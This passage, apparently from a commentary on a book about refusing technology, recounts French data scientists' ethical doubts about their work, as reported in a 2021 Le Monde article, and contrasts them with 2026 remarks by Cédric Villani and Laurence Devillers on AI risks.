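Judging by the publisher's note, David's own contribution to this debate is her experience inside the industry. Other French data specialists have publicly described how working in it affected them. In late 2021 Raybaud interviewed several of them for *Le Monde* in *« J'ai quitté le job le plus sexy du XXIe siècle »* ("I quit the sexiest job of the 21st century"). One of them, Florence Drouet, had written algorithms that helped robots navigate confined spaces. She chose a medical start-up to be useful, then realised that it also supplied technology to the military. She came to think that humanoid robots would replace factory workers on a massive scale and consume resources that the climate crisis made scarce. She resigned in 2018 and moved to an ecological community to work on simple, low-energy technology.

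Romain Boucher spent three years as a data consultant, partly on projects for ministries. The "yellow vest" protests of 2018 led him to reconsider his assignments, which he felt served a cold kind of rationalisation, for example through algorithms that track down benefit fraud. He resigned in 2020, published a report against the belief that technology can solve every problem, and started a collective for employees whose work conflicts with their values. He said that many data scientists felt the same loss of meaning, but that few changed careers because they lacked alternatives and the pay was good.

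Others stayed, and hundreds of young data scientists joined Data for Good, a volunteer community that maps river pollution and uses satellite images to find damaged forests. Théo Alves Da Costa, one of its organisers, had considered giving up but decided he could achieve more by working with companies. Elian Masnada, an engineering school teacher, told Raybaud that only a tool's use can be bad, never the tool itself. Boucher disagreed, arguing that the technique itself was a problem because it could not exist without thousands of energy-hungry data centres.

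Boucher comes closest to David and Sauviat, since he too rejects the idea of a neutral tool. But his argument is based on electricity and surveillance, and his remedy begins with individuals who resign, whereas David and Sauviat ask what a whole society may refuse. We can't tell from Raybaud's interviews how common such doubts were, because she chose people with a story to tell. Data courses still attracted plenty of students. We also can't learn anything from the interviews about David, who may have left her profession, stayed in it or changed jobs.

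By the end of 2026 some of the people closest to official AI policy sounded more worried than in 2018. *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd'hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026) reported that Cédric Villani, who led the 2018 report on national strategy, warned that AI might replace mathematicians and admitted that scientists had been naive. On 4 December *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026) introduced an interview with Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, who expects major risks "without guardrails". This implies that AI with proper guardrails would be acceptable. De Ganay and Gillot could have agreed with that in 2017, but David and Sauviat would still object.
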